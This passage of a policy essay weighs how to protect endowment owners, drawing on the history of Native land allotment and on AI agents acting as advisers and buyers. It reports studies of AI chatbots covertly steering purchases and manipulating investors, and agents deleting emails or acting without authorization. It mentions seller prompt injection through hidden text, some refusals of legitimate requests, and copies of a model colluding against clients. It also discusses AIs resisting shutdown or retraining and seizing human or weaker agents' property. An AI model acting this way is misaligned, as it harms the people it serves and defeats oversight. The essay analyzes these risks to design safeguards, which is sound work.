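The rule against trustees dealing with themselves therefore matters more than the fee cap, and it has to cover relatives and associates. One guardian, a former county judge, transferred a $2,400 house to his sister-in-law for $1. She then sold it to his ward, a blind Osage man named Gratomesahe, for $4,800. The law should require courts to cancel such deals and take back the profit without considering whether the price was fair, since the trustee usually controls the evidence about the price. Open bidding would help with deals between strangers. The Meriam survey proposed that agencies post a list of land for lease, with a minimum value for each plot, and wait a week or ten days before accepting an offer.

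Independent audits could catch the guardians who do the most damage, even if auditors check only a few accounts. Suppose they choose one account in 20 at random each year and always recognize theft. A guardian who steals from 30 wards has a 79 percent chance of being caught within a year. One who steals from a single ward has a 5 percent chance in any one year and a 40 percent chance over ten years. The auditors must not depend on the trustee or the local court for their jobs, or they could end up like Mott and Barnard. Publishing the results would also let outsiders notice patterns. A retired Canadian judge quoted by Hallman in Oklahoma Watch was surprised that Oklahoma's guardianship files are closed and thought courts could protect families' privacy without sealing them.

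Letting beneficiaries choose their trustee addresses the conflict of interest more directly. Willis Berryhill, a Native man in Oklahoma, voluntarily left more than $57,000 with the federal office for safekeeping, and it was still there when he died in 1923. The administrator of his estate, a bank cashier, then withdrew it and spent $5,000 on the funeral. The *Oklahoma Statutes* now let adults nominate their own guardian. But buyers can influence this choice too. Millie Naharkey's abductors had her sign papers that made their own lawyer her attorney. People should therefore choose from a list of licensed trustees who may not pay anyone for referrals, and those who don't choose should stay in a low-cost public fund.

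The right to remove a trustee is as important as the right to choose one, because a good choice can turn out badly. That right does little good if the owner must first prove misconduct to a judge who is friendly to the trustee, as Martha Axe Roberts tried to do. Owners should be able to move an account to another approved trustee without giving a reason. In a single national fund, where moving isn't possible, they could vote on some of the board members. Each owner would have little influence, but some board members would depend on the owners for their seats.

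Paying people directly is the cheapest way to protect their income. If an allowance had gone straight to Ledcie Stechi's grandmother, Whiteman could not have kept her from buying food. But cash can be stolen. Kelsey's office found that thieves met people leaving with large royalty payments and had robbed them by the next morning, so it gave recipients enough for the day and mailed a check for the rest to their home post office. Small, frequent deposits into a protected account would give the same protection now.

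Most adults in an endowment would then need only a fund that invests for everyone and pays each person directly, not a personal guardian. Young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities would still need someone to spend money for them. The 1925 law is a reasonable model for children. It limited the quarterly payment to the parent or guardian who actually cared for the child, and the Secretary invested the rest. It should also have let a teacher, doctor or relative ask for more when the child was hungry or ill.

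## Giving owners AI advisers against better-informed buyers

An adult without a guardian still has to deal with buyers, lenders and salespeople, and in an economy of AI agents many of these may be far more capable than the owner. But AI could also give every owner an interpreter, a lawyer and a financial adviser at low cost. The protection this offers depends on how capable the adviser is compared with the other side's agent, and on whether it acts in the owner's interest.

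### Losing property lawfully

Some people who write about the risks of AI expect owners to lose their property even if AI agents obey every law. In the bluntest version of this argument, an AI far more capable than people could find a way to get owners to sign their property away in a binding contract. In another version, AI agents could gradually acquire nearly everything by being much better than companies at using small print, manipulative advertising and lobbying, which companies already use.

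People who hold this view sometimes cite the English enclosures, in which landowners took over land that villagers had used in common, often with Parliament's approval. Critics answer that enclosure probably raised farm output and helped later generations become richer. Those gains did little for the villagers who spent the rest of their lives as landless laborers.

The most common reply is that competing AI agents would bid prices up toward what a holding is worth. Agents that cheat people would also get a bad reputation. And people could hire AI representatives as capable as the buyers' agents, much as they hire lawyers now.

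Competition helps owners only if they or their agents wait for rival offers and compare them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants and contractors. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool worked perfectly, but did much worse in larger markets. All the models strongly favored the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. Newer models may favor the first offer less. A law could also reduce its advantage by requiring a waiting period and several bids before any sale.

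Reputation has a different weakness, because owners who don't know they got a bad price have nothing to report.

### Bargaining through unequal agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude models trade their belongings for a week. Claude asked each person what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then got $100 to spend, and it wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

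For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These gaps were about 12 to 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. One person's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, people rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so owners could not make up for a weaker agent by giving it tougher instructions.

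The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and little was at stake. Opus may also have been better at finding promising deals, which would exaggerate its bargaining advantage. But another experiment, with much more expensive goods, supports the same conclusion. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models negotiate simulated sales of real products, including cars and houses. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost.

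Zhu and colleagues compared several pairs of models on 39 negotiations that all the pairs had completed. Compared with deals where both sides had a strong agent, buyers with weaker agents paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with weaker agents received 7 to 14 percent less. The sellers' losses are more relevant to an endowment, because an owner who trades shares for cash is a seller. That owner could do even worse, because the sellers in the experiment knew more than the buyers, while an endowment's owner would probably know less.

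Some of the agents also failed at simpler tasks. The model that went over budget most often did so in about 12 percent of its deals. Several buyer agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price.

The models in both experiments are now out of date, and gaps between future models could be larger or smaller. But Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 came from the same company and generation, so even a modest difference in quality can cost the weaker side money.

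### Talking owners into a sale

Owners who make their own decisions face a different danger, persuasion by the other side's AI. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book after randomly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how many noticed that a chatbot was promoting something.

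| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | – |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

Another group received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, but 55.5 percent still chose one. That was not significantly lower than the 61.2 percent without labels.

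People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. This predicted their choices better than the chatbot's praise for the sponsored book did. An AI adviser could similarly steer an owner toward selling by explaining a proposed sale at length and saying little about keeping the shares. The five models, each from a different company, were about equally persuasive, so choosing a well-known model does not protect an owner from the company that writes its instructions.

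These percentages may not apply to an endowment, because most people take less care over a book than over their life savings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, some of them about investing. In the investing experiments, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either read cards that favored one fund or discussed the choice with an AI secretly instructed to favor it. Those who talked to the AI were more likely to switch to the fund it favored, and more likely to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen.

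One version of the AI was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as fear or false urgency, and the other was instructed not to deceive anyone. The manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds or got them to stake money. A law against lying to owners would therefore leave a sales agent with much of its power to persuade. The results varied by country and subject, and the AI had less success with choices about health supplements, so no single figure is a general measure of AI persuasion.

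### How small disadvantages add up

A 2 percent loss on one trade is tolerable, but repeated losses compound, as annual fees do. Suppose an owner repeatedly exchanges the entire holding for assets worth a fraction d less than a fair exchange would bring. After n trades, the owner has (1 − d)^n of what fair trading would have left. If d is 2 percent, the owner has 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, of that amount after 50 trades. Someone who trades once a week would make that many trades within a year.

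| Disadvantage per trade | Lost after 1 trade | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 7% | 7% | 30% | 52% | 97% |
| 14% | 14% | 53% | 78% | over 99.9% |

Limiting the number of trades protects owners even if nobody knows how large their disadvantage is. Limiting the size of each trade also helps. If owners could exchange only a tenth of their holdings at a time, they would lose less than 10 percent of their holdings over 50 trades at a 2 percent disadvantage.

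Owners could not rely on spotting the problem on their own. Suppose luck typically makes a trade turn out 20 percent better or worse than it should. The average of n trades then varies by about 20/√n percent, so it takes around 400 trades for a 2 percent disadvantage to stand out from luck. By then, an owner who lost 2 percent on each trade would have almost nothing left. But if 400 owners made one trade each and pooled their records, they could detect the same disadvantage after each losing only about 2 percent. An endowment should therefore collect the results of every trade, compare them with market prices and publish each adviser's average.

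### What a trustworthy adviser needs

An AI adviser has to be loyal to the owner as well as helpful. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shopping service that earns a 20 percent commission on sales. The service's AI may find customers something they like, but the commission gives it a reason to pass over a cheaper product that pays none. Similarly, an adviser that earned a commission when owners sold their endowments would have a reason to recommend selling.

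The adviser also has to be independent of the buyer. In the Baltimore settlement cases, regulators alleged that the buyer was paying the lawyer who was supposed to advise the sellers. An AI adviser's connection to the buyer could be harder to see. If the adviser and the buyer's agent run on the same model, they may miss the same problems. Some people who worry about AI risk also think that if the model has goals of its own, its copies might cooperate against the client.

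AI advisers may already do some of the work better than most human advisers. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared how AI models and people responded to the same kinds of investment scenarios. The models were better at detecting fraud and resisting pressure from investors who wanted to go ahead. An honest AI adviser might have saved Mrs. Blackbird's property on the Omaha Reservation by telling her that the paper in front of her was a deed.

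But an AI adviser that outperforms a human one may still leave the owner at a disadvantage if the buyer has a better AI. Even equal ability does not guarantee a fair price. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyzes dealings between people and AI using Nash bargaining, a standard model in which each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus a share of the gain that depends on its bargaining power.

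The owner in the earlier example needs cash so urgently that a $20,000 endowment is worth only $4,000 to them. Selling it to a buyer who values it at $20,000 creates a gain of $16,000. If the owner has a weak agent that wins a quarter of this gain, the price is $8,000. An agent as good as the buyer's wins half, which raises the price to $12,000. This is still $8,000 below the full value, because the adviser improves the owner's bargaining power but not their options if they don't sell. A rival bidder or an emergency advance would help more.

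Finally, owners need a way to check advice that they cannot fully understand. They could consult a rival adviser and, if the two disagree, ask for the earliest date on which their predictions differ. If one predicts that the endowment will pay $1,000 next year and the other predicts $1,200, the owner can wait a year and see which was right. This fails if the advisers agree about everything in the next three months but disagree about the effects a sale would have in five years. In that case the owner should usually keep the shares, since an owner can normally sell later but cannot normally undo a sale.

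A second opinion is worth much more if it is independent. If two advisers each wrongly approve 10 percent of bad sales and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only 1 percent of those sales. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, both will approve 10 percent.

### Advice that owners ignore

Excellent advice does not help people who override it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three. In different games, they could ask an AI for advice, have it coach them or let it negotiate for them. The AI's proposals created more total gain than the players' own, but players who used it as an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions. Delegating seemed to work better because it gave players no chance to override the AI's proposals, though the evidence that it benefited the individual player was only suggestive.

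Full delegation also carries the risk that an AI agent will act without the owner's permission. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, describe a security researcher who told an AI agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but the agent deleted them without it. They also cite a British government report in which agents took unauthorized actions in 19 of 122 test cases. An agent that took unauthorized actions with an endowment account could do permanent harm.

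A reasonable compromise would let the adviser refuse offers for the owner but not accept them. Mistakenly accepting an offer could cost the owner the endowment, a greater loss than the good price they might miss through a mistaken refusal. Owners who worry about their own moments of weakness, as Allen Patawa did, could also authorize the adviser to delay any sale by a month. But the law should not give the adviser a permanent veto, because that would make it a kind of guardian over people whom no court had found unable to decide for themselves.

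### Duties of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone legally required to put another person's interests first, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that human agents have a similar duty to act loyally in everything connected with their work for a client. But *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that this duty does not currently apply to conversational AI.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want to impose it on both the company that develops the model and the company that offers it to users, especially in areas such as finance and health. They doubt that disclosing conflicts of interest is enough, because users can't see which options an agent passed over or how it made its choice. The weak effect of the "Sponsored" labels supports this doubt.

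A US Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would partly establish such a duty. It would let people appoint registered AI agents to deal with large online platforms for them. The agents would have to avoid foreseeable harm to the user, keep records the user could inspect, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract or form of consent could waive these duties. This rule is valuable because officials and buyers often used allottees' signatures against them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner formally introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and that it is now in committee.

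The June draft would need changes to protect an endowment:

- It covers agents only in their dealings with platforms that have more than 50 million American users, so a small company buying endowment payments would fall outside it.
- It forbids an agent to benefit itself at the user's expense, but the party that usually benefits is the company behind the agent. The ban on foreseeable harm may fill this gap, though a direct ban on benefits to the company would be safer.
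- The standard of a prudent person is too low for negotiations against an AI that outperforms any person. An adviser should have to match the best agents that buyers commonly use.
- Independent certifiers could not get most of their revenue from any one provider, but they could get all of it from the industry as a whole.

The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that sellers may try to influence agents with hidden text, a technique called prompt injection. An endowment could put most of this risk on buyers by making a sale valid only after the owner confirms it directly with the fund, so that buyers would gain little by tricking the adviser alone.

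Someone would also have to test whether advisers are loyal in practice. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* attempts this with 47 scenarios. It found that a model sometimes refused legitimate requests because it wrongly treated them as unauthorized, which shows that excessive caution can also fail a client. The project warns that its pass rates apply only to those scenarios. A buyer's agent could look for situations the test does not cover, so testers would have to keep adding scenarios.

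An adviser is also of little use if the other side refuses to deal with it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that platforms should generally let a user's agent do whatever the user could do there, unless they can identify a concrete risk. The law could go further for endowments and void any sale in which the buyer kept the terms from the owner's adviser.

### Paying for advice

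The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects duties of loyalty to push providers away from advertising and toward subscriptions or flat fees. In Anthropic's survey after its experiment, 46 percent of respondents said they would pay, but employees of an AI company are not typical customers. Subscriptions would also give the best protection to the people with the most property. A good adviser that cost $300 a year would take 30 percent of the income from an endowment that pays $1,000, but only 0.6 percent of a $50,000 income.

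Individual owners would struggle to match what buyers can spend on AI agents. A 2 percent advantage on a $20,000 holding is worth $400. A buyer who expects to make a million such trades could profitably spend almost $400 million developing a better agent, while each owner has at most $400 at stake. If the endowment pooled owners' money, it could afford an agent of similar quality for everyone.

The endowment should therefore pay for a basic adviser, at a flat rate whether or not the owner sells. It should not run the only adviser, because a fund that wants to keep assets under its management has a reason to discourage every sale, and a single adviser would expose all owners to the same mistake. Owners could choose among several approved providers, including nonprofits. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* suggests that a guarantee of loyalty could distinguish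 nonprofit agents from commercial ones.

### When an adviser can replace a sale ban

Advice is a good substitute for a ban when the owner mainly lacks information, the decision involves money they can afford to lose, and someone can compare the price with other prices. Most dealings in wealth above the protected basic holding meet these conditions. Owners may not need a negotiator to exchange one broad fund for another, because the endowment can make the exchange at published prices.

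Advice helps people much less when they sell because they need money. Tsomah, the Kiowa woman who expected from the start to lose her land, needed money for groceries more than she needed a warning. An adviser also cannot protect someone like Millie Naharkey, whose abductors controlled whom she could talk to. A ban on sales can help in such a case, because it makes a signature obtained by force worthless to the person who holds it.

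Loyal advisers can make a coordination problem worse. In the earlier example of 100 owners with $100 shares, an adviser who expects the other owners to sell should tell its client to take the buyer's $60. If all 100 advisers reason this way, each gives sound advice and every owner loses $40. A majority vote before any sale, or a single adviser representing all the owners, would prevent this.

The basic holding should therefore stay under a sale ban even if advisers become very good. Owners' freedom to negotiate over assets above that holding could depend on how well their advisers perform. Regulators could regularly test advisers against the strongest agents that buyers use and track owners' pooled trading results. If owners began losing more than about 0.5 percent per trade, which would cost them 22 percent over 50 trades, the endowment could suspend private deals and allow only exchanges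 at published prices until the advisers caught up.

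## Keeping the protective rules in force

Sale bans, creditor protections and duties of loyalty last only as long as the laws behind them. The people who can change those laws may want the property, as many American voters and officials wanted Native land. AI agents might also become strong enough to ignore or rewrite human law. Writers on AI disagree about whether agents would have reasons to leave human property alone, and the allotment era offers some evidence.

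### A treaty promise that Congress broke

The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 required three-quarters of the adult Kiowa, Comanche and Apache men to consent to any cession of land, so applying this protection depended on someone counting the men. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), 456 men signed the agreement of October 1892, and the federal agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, which meant 422 signatures were enough. The agreement also promised land to the agent who certified the count, an army officer and other named "friends of the Indians", as if they were members of the tribes.

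In 1899 the Senate asked the Secretary of the Interior to check the count. A payment roll from early 1893 listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short. If men aged 18 to 20 also counted, it was 87 short. That October, 571 men met in council and asked Congress not to ratify the agreement. They argued that the climate suited cattle rather than crops, and that the planned allotments were too small for grazing.

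Congress ratified the agreement anyway. In 1900 a House committee attached it to a bill about the Fort Hall reservation in Idaho and left the bill's title unchanged. Congress dropped the gift to the agent and the officer and added 480,000 acres of shared grazing land, but it never submitted the new terms to the tribes. Lone Wolf sued in June 1901. While his appeal was pending, the president opened the surplus land to settlers, starting on August 6. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in January 1903, the land had been open for 17 months.

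The tribes argued that the treaty had given them a property interest protected by the Fifth Amendment. Justice Edward White, writing for the Court, replied that Congress had full power over tribal property and could break a treaty. He said judges had to presume that Congress had acted in good faith, and that if it had injured the tribes, the tribes should ask Congress for a remedy. White quoted an earlier ruling that tribes needed federal protection because people in the surrounding states were "often their deadliest enemies", but Congress was now using this protective power to give the tribes' land to settlers.

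White also called the transaction "a mere change in the form of investment", since the tribes received $2 million for about 2.15 million acres. This reasoning would be dangerous for an endowment. A government could take citizens' shares in AI companies, give them government bonds of equal value, and say that nobody had lost anything. In a fast-growing economy, people who held the bonds would soon have far less wealth than people who held shares.

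The *Lone Wolf* precedent still stands, although EBSCO's reference article *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes that later rulings recognize constitutional limits on Congress, particularly over property and due process. In *Choate*, nine years after *Lone Wolf*, the Supreme Court treated individual allottees' tax exemptions as property. Common ownership protects people from their own bad bargains, but in these two cases the Court protected an individual right better than a tribal one.

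### Who wanted the land

*Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024) explains why treaty promises weakened. Before about 1870, the United States made treaties because it could not simply take the land. After the Civil War its military advantage grew, and farming, ranching and mining interests in the western states pressed for more land. Keeping the old promises no longer served the government's interests, so it began taking land in ways its own courts might later have overturned.

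Allen and Leonard argue that the government reduced this risk by filling the land with settlers. A homesteader got land free by living on it and improving it, usually for five years. Once families had built houses and farms, a tribe that won in court could expect money, not the land. To test this, Allen and Leonard classified land as ceded if a tribe had agreed to give it up for payment, and as taken if the government had acted alone or over the tribe's opposition. Among plots claimed after 1895, those on taken land were 8.4 percentage points more likely than those on ceded land to go to homesteaders rather than cash buyers. In Montana, 84 percent of the land that officials opened to larger homesteads under a 1909 law was taken land.

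This pattern could have arisen without officials planning it, because doubtful title lowers the price of land, and homesteaders would end up with plots that nobody would buy at the minimum price of $1.25 an acre. Better evidence of intent is that even people who paid for surplus reservation land had to live on it. Whether or not officials planned it, settlement made the losses hard to reverse. At White Earth, Congress eventually paid the heirs and let the current holders keep the land.

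A government could make the seizure of an endowment permanent in a similar way, by distributing the shares among millions of other accounts. Courts would then hesitate to take the shares back from people who had done nothing wrong. An endowment law should therefore delay any change to people's holdings until all appeals are over.

The economist Fred McChesney suggested that the Indian Office had its own financial motive, because both starting and ending allotment increased its budget. In *The Political Economy Of American Indian Allotment Revisited*, Gregg and Cooper tested this with better data on the office's funding from 1877 to 1945 and found no support for it. Pressure from people who wanted the land remains a more convincing explanation.

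Native people could not outvote them. They made up only about 0.3 percent of the population in 1900, and Congress did not make all of them citizens until 1924. If every citizen had an endowment, a majority of voters would have a reason to defend the endowments. That majority would probably be their best political protection, but only while elections still determine what the government does.

### The argument from shared property law

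Elections could lose that power if AI agents, or the people who command them, no longer needed anyone's consent. One reason for optimism is that the agents might need property law to deal with each other. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in a 2009 essay, "Prefer Law to Values". Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, develops the argument further in *The case for AI property rights*.

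Assadi asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth. They have enough votes to amend the Constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi's main answer is that seizing it would make everyone else wonder whether they were next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. In the same way, agents that owned property would hesitate to expropriate people, even people who no longer produced anything. Assadi wants advanced AI agents to have the right to earn wages and own property so that they would have something to lose.

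This argument requires that seizing human wealth destroy at least as much wealth as the agents take. Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth, AI agents own the rest, and a seizure would destroy a fraction d of all wealth by shaking everyone's trust in property. Seizing the human share would change the agents' holdings from 1 − h to 1 − d, so they would gain only if d is smaller than h. If people own half of all wealth, the seizure must destroy at least half of all wealth to leave the agents no better off. If people own 1 percent, a 1 percent loss is enough. Dilution of the human share would therefore reduce the agents' incentive to seize it, though it hurts people in other ways.

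But if the agents are confident that the seizures will stop with humans, d is close to zero and even 1 percent is worth taking. The argument therefore depends on whether agents would see the seizure of human property as a threat to their own.

In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan doubted that AI agents would keep protecting people's property, because they could tell who still does useful work and cut off only those who don't, including people. Assadi replied that today's useful agents will also become obsolete and live on their savings, as people would, so they have reason to fear a rule that lets others rob the useless. Even agents with nothing to fear might not rob people, because weaker agents might then refuse to go on working for the same wages.

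This is a good reply, but it assumes that AI keeps improving and that older agents cannot upgrade themselves. Filan also pointed out that strong agents could seize weaker agents' computers and run copies of themselves there. The copies would replace the striking workers, and being able to make them gives AI agents a motive for conquest that human conquerors did not have.

Filan also pointed out that with many AI systems, one might try to seize property even if each is unlikely to. If each of 100 systems independently had a 0.5 percent chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try would be 39 percent. Assadi agreed that one seizure could set off a chain reaction, but thought that other agents might prevent it to protect the whole system. Assadi put the risk of an outcome like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if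 they don't. Much of the remaining risk came from the possibility that a single AI quickly becomes powerful enough to need nobody's cooperation.

### Making peace pay

In their 2026 law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal for a different reason. A company can now shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own. This would give a capable AI a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off with peace.

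If AIs could make contracts and own property, both sides would gain from trade as long as they stayed at peace. The payoffs in the table are invented to illustrate the difference.

| What happens | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 3 each | 13 each |
| Only one attacks | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

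Without trade, a side that expects peace does better to attack, because it gets 5 instead of 3. With trade, it does better to keep the peace, because it gets 13 instead of 5. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better to attack, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes a stable peace possible in this example, but only if each side trusts the other to keep it.

In the example, trade has to add more than 2 to each side's payoff to have this effect, so people must still have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein expect human labor to keep some value for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour doing research. It gains by paying a person $200 for a task that would take the AI an hour, even if the person needs all day. But this works only while AI capacity is scarce. If anyone can run another copy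 of the AI for $5 an hour, nobody will pay a person $200 for the task. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on human labor keeping its value, since it allows for people who live entirely off income from their property.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that a promise not to shut AIs down would do little for peace on its own, because it helps AIs only at people's expense and nobody can guarantee that people will keep it as AIs improve. By the same reasoning, an endowment would be insecure once people have nothing to sell, because their dividends would then benefit them at the expense of agents that could use the capital. In the model, agents have a reason to respect human property only while trading with people is worth more than taking what they own.

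Both proposals have a drawback for human owners. Assadi expects AI agents to end up with most property, which is the dilution that Millidge and others fear. Companies also have no clear reason to build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi suggests that they could train AIs to want to hand over their earnings, or that the law could give the developer a share. Filan objected that anyone who could reliably train AIs this way could also train them to do whatever else they wanted, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi replied that later generations of AI may drift away from their original values, and that property rights would matter most then.

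### Rules that leave people out

Critics on AI forums reply that agents could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as people keep contracts with one another but fence off land where animals live. Assadi responds that AI agents could explain a trade to a person, whereas people cannot explain one to an ant. Amazon also doesn't steal from someone selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far more sophisticated than the seller.

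The critics' historical example is colonialism. European powers fought each other constantly but still divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves. A Native leader would have been badly mistaken to expect that, once his nation had signed treaties, the rules Europeans used with each other would protect it too. Filan names the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as someone who makes such comparisons.

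Assadi answers that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Aztec royalty joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands until 1948. Assadi accepts that the colonists of Tasmania took almost everything, but attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system.

Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy toward the tribes with Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson wanted tribes to take up intensive farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth as much land and the government could acquire the rest. Jackson expelled the Cherokee and other tribes despite their treaties, even though the Cherokee had adopted modern farming. Assadi considers the expulsions irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes learned not to trust American offers and later wars became more costly.

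Jefferson's policy should give little reassurance to someone who depends on an endowment, because people might keep only a tenth of their property if AI agents followed it. Assadi describes the policy as economically rational, though not necessarily just, and believes that it relied on partly coerced sales. The drawback Assadi finds in Jackson's policy is that removal made other tribes distrust the government. This doesn't support the argument about AI, which requires removal to have made settlers doubt their own titles.

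### Settlers kept their titles

Settlers' titles became more secure. Murtazashvili's *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands* describes how many settlers began as squatters on federal land. They formed clubs that recorded members' claims and intimidated outsiders who bid against them at auctions. Congress responded with dozens of laws that let squatters buy the land they occupied, typically 160 acres at $1.25 an acre, and officials hardly ever evicted those who failed to pay. In 1830 Congress passed both a general law of this kind and the Indian Removal Act, which authorized the removal of people who held land under treaties.

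Murtazashvili calls this selective enforcement, in which a government reliably protects some groups' property at the expense of others. Similarly, in Mexico, powerful coalitions secured protection for their own assets while the government seized other people's. *The chronic uncertainty of American Indian property rights* (Alston, Crepelle and colleagues, 2021) attributes the settlers' security to political limits on the government and to courts where they could defend their claims, while Native owners had far less of both.

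The taking of Native land did not destroy settlers' confidence in property. By the end of the nineteenth century, millions of them held land with little fear that the government would take it. When the earlier taking of Native land threatened some non-Native titles at White Earth in 1977, Congress passed a special law that made those titles secure again.

This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can expropriate one group without frightening everyone else. Lenin's government seized property from almost the whole population, and Assadi notes that Russian industrial output fell by 80 percent, though a civil war was also under way. The United States took land from a small group that it legally treated as wards and that many voters despised. Settlers had no reason to think they would be treated as wards next. AI agents could just as easily write a rule that applied only to humans.

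The history does not show that they would write one. Human owners and AI agents would begin under the same property law, while the tribes had a separate legal status from the start. Agents might also differ too much to unite against people, and weaker agents might feel more threatened by stronger ones than by people. An agent that expects next year's model to surpass it also has a reason for caution that no settler had. These differences make Assadi's outcome more plausible than it was for Native owners, but people should not rely on it for their food.

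### Safeguards in the law

The settlers' experience suggests giving people the same kind of property that powerful owners have. An endowment fund could hold the same class of shares as company founders, pension funds, and AI agents, if the law lets AI agents own property. A law that cut the dividends on those shares would then hurt everyone who held them.

This conflicts with some of the protections discussed earlier. A sale ban, a tax exemption and a rule against creditors all make endowments a separate category that lawmakers could target. The best compromise is to attach these protections to the owner's account and keep the shares inside it ordinary. Lawmakers could still abolish the accounts, but it would be harder for them to reduce the value of the shares without affecting other shareholders. Equal legal status also offers only limited protection, since many allottees had it through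 fee patents and still lost their land.

A constitutional clause would make it harder for a temporary majority to abolish the accounts. In the United States, three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment, so any 13 states could block the removal of such a clause. *Lone Wolf* suggests that the clause should describe each person's units as individual property, forbid the government to exchange them for other assets without consent, and let courts order the return of the units themselves. If a change requires the owners' consent, an independent body should count the votes. A constitution can do little, though, against a government or an AI strong enough to ignore the courts.

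People could also let only humans vote. Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably would not need political rights to make peace worthwhile. An agent could then own property and sign contracts without voting on the laws that protect human owners. Settlers could vote and stood to gain from taking Native land, and it seems wise not to put AI agents in the same position. Rich agents could still pay for lobbying and campaigns unless the law restricted that too.

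### Votes, foreign holdings and shutdown devices

Votes attached to shares give people some control over companies. Trammell and Ho mention that companies could also let minority shareholders veto certain changes. This veto would protect people better than ordinary votes if their share of the economy is shrinking. An endowment that starts with 51 percent of the votes, and whose share of the votes halves every 14 years, would lose its majority almost immediately and fall below one-third in under nine years. A veto that does not depend on the number of shares would last longer, but managers could move the business to a new company where nobody had a veto. Neither votes nor a veto can stop a legislature from changing the law.

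Holding assets in several countries protects the endowment against a single hostile government. Suppose each country has a 1 percent chance per year of seizing the endowment's assets there. If all the assets are in one country, the endowment has about a 40 percent chance of losing everything within 50 years. Dividing them equally among five countries with independent risks leaves the average loss at about 40 percent but reduces the chance of losing everything to about 1 percent.

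The risks may not be independent, especially if the same AI agents operate everywhere. Foreign owners are also an easy political target because, like the many Native owners who were not citizens, they cannot vote in the country where their assets are held. A fund should therefore favor countries that would suffer if other governments retaliated.

The most drastic safeguard would give owners physical control of their capital. Trammell and Ho describe a version of universal basic capital in which each citizen owns equipment with a device that can redirect, shut down or even destroy it. Owners could then stop production, as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho present the idea mainly as an extreme case to illustrate direct control, and they warn that putting such devices in critical infrastructure would create immense risks.

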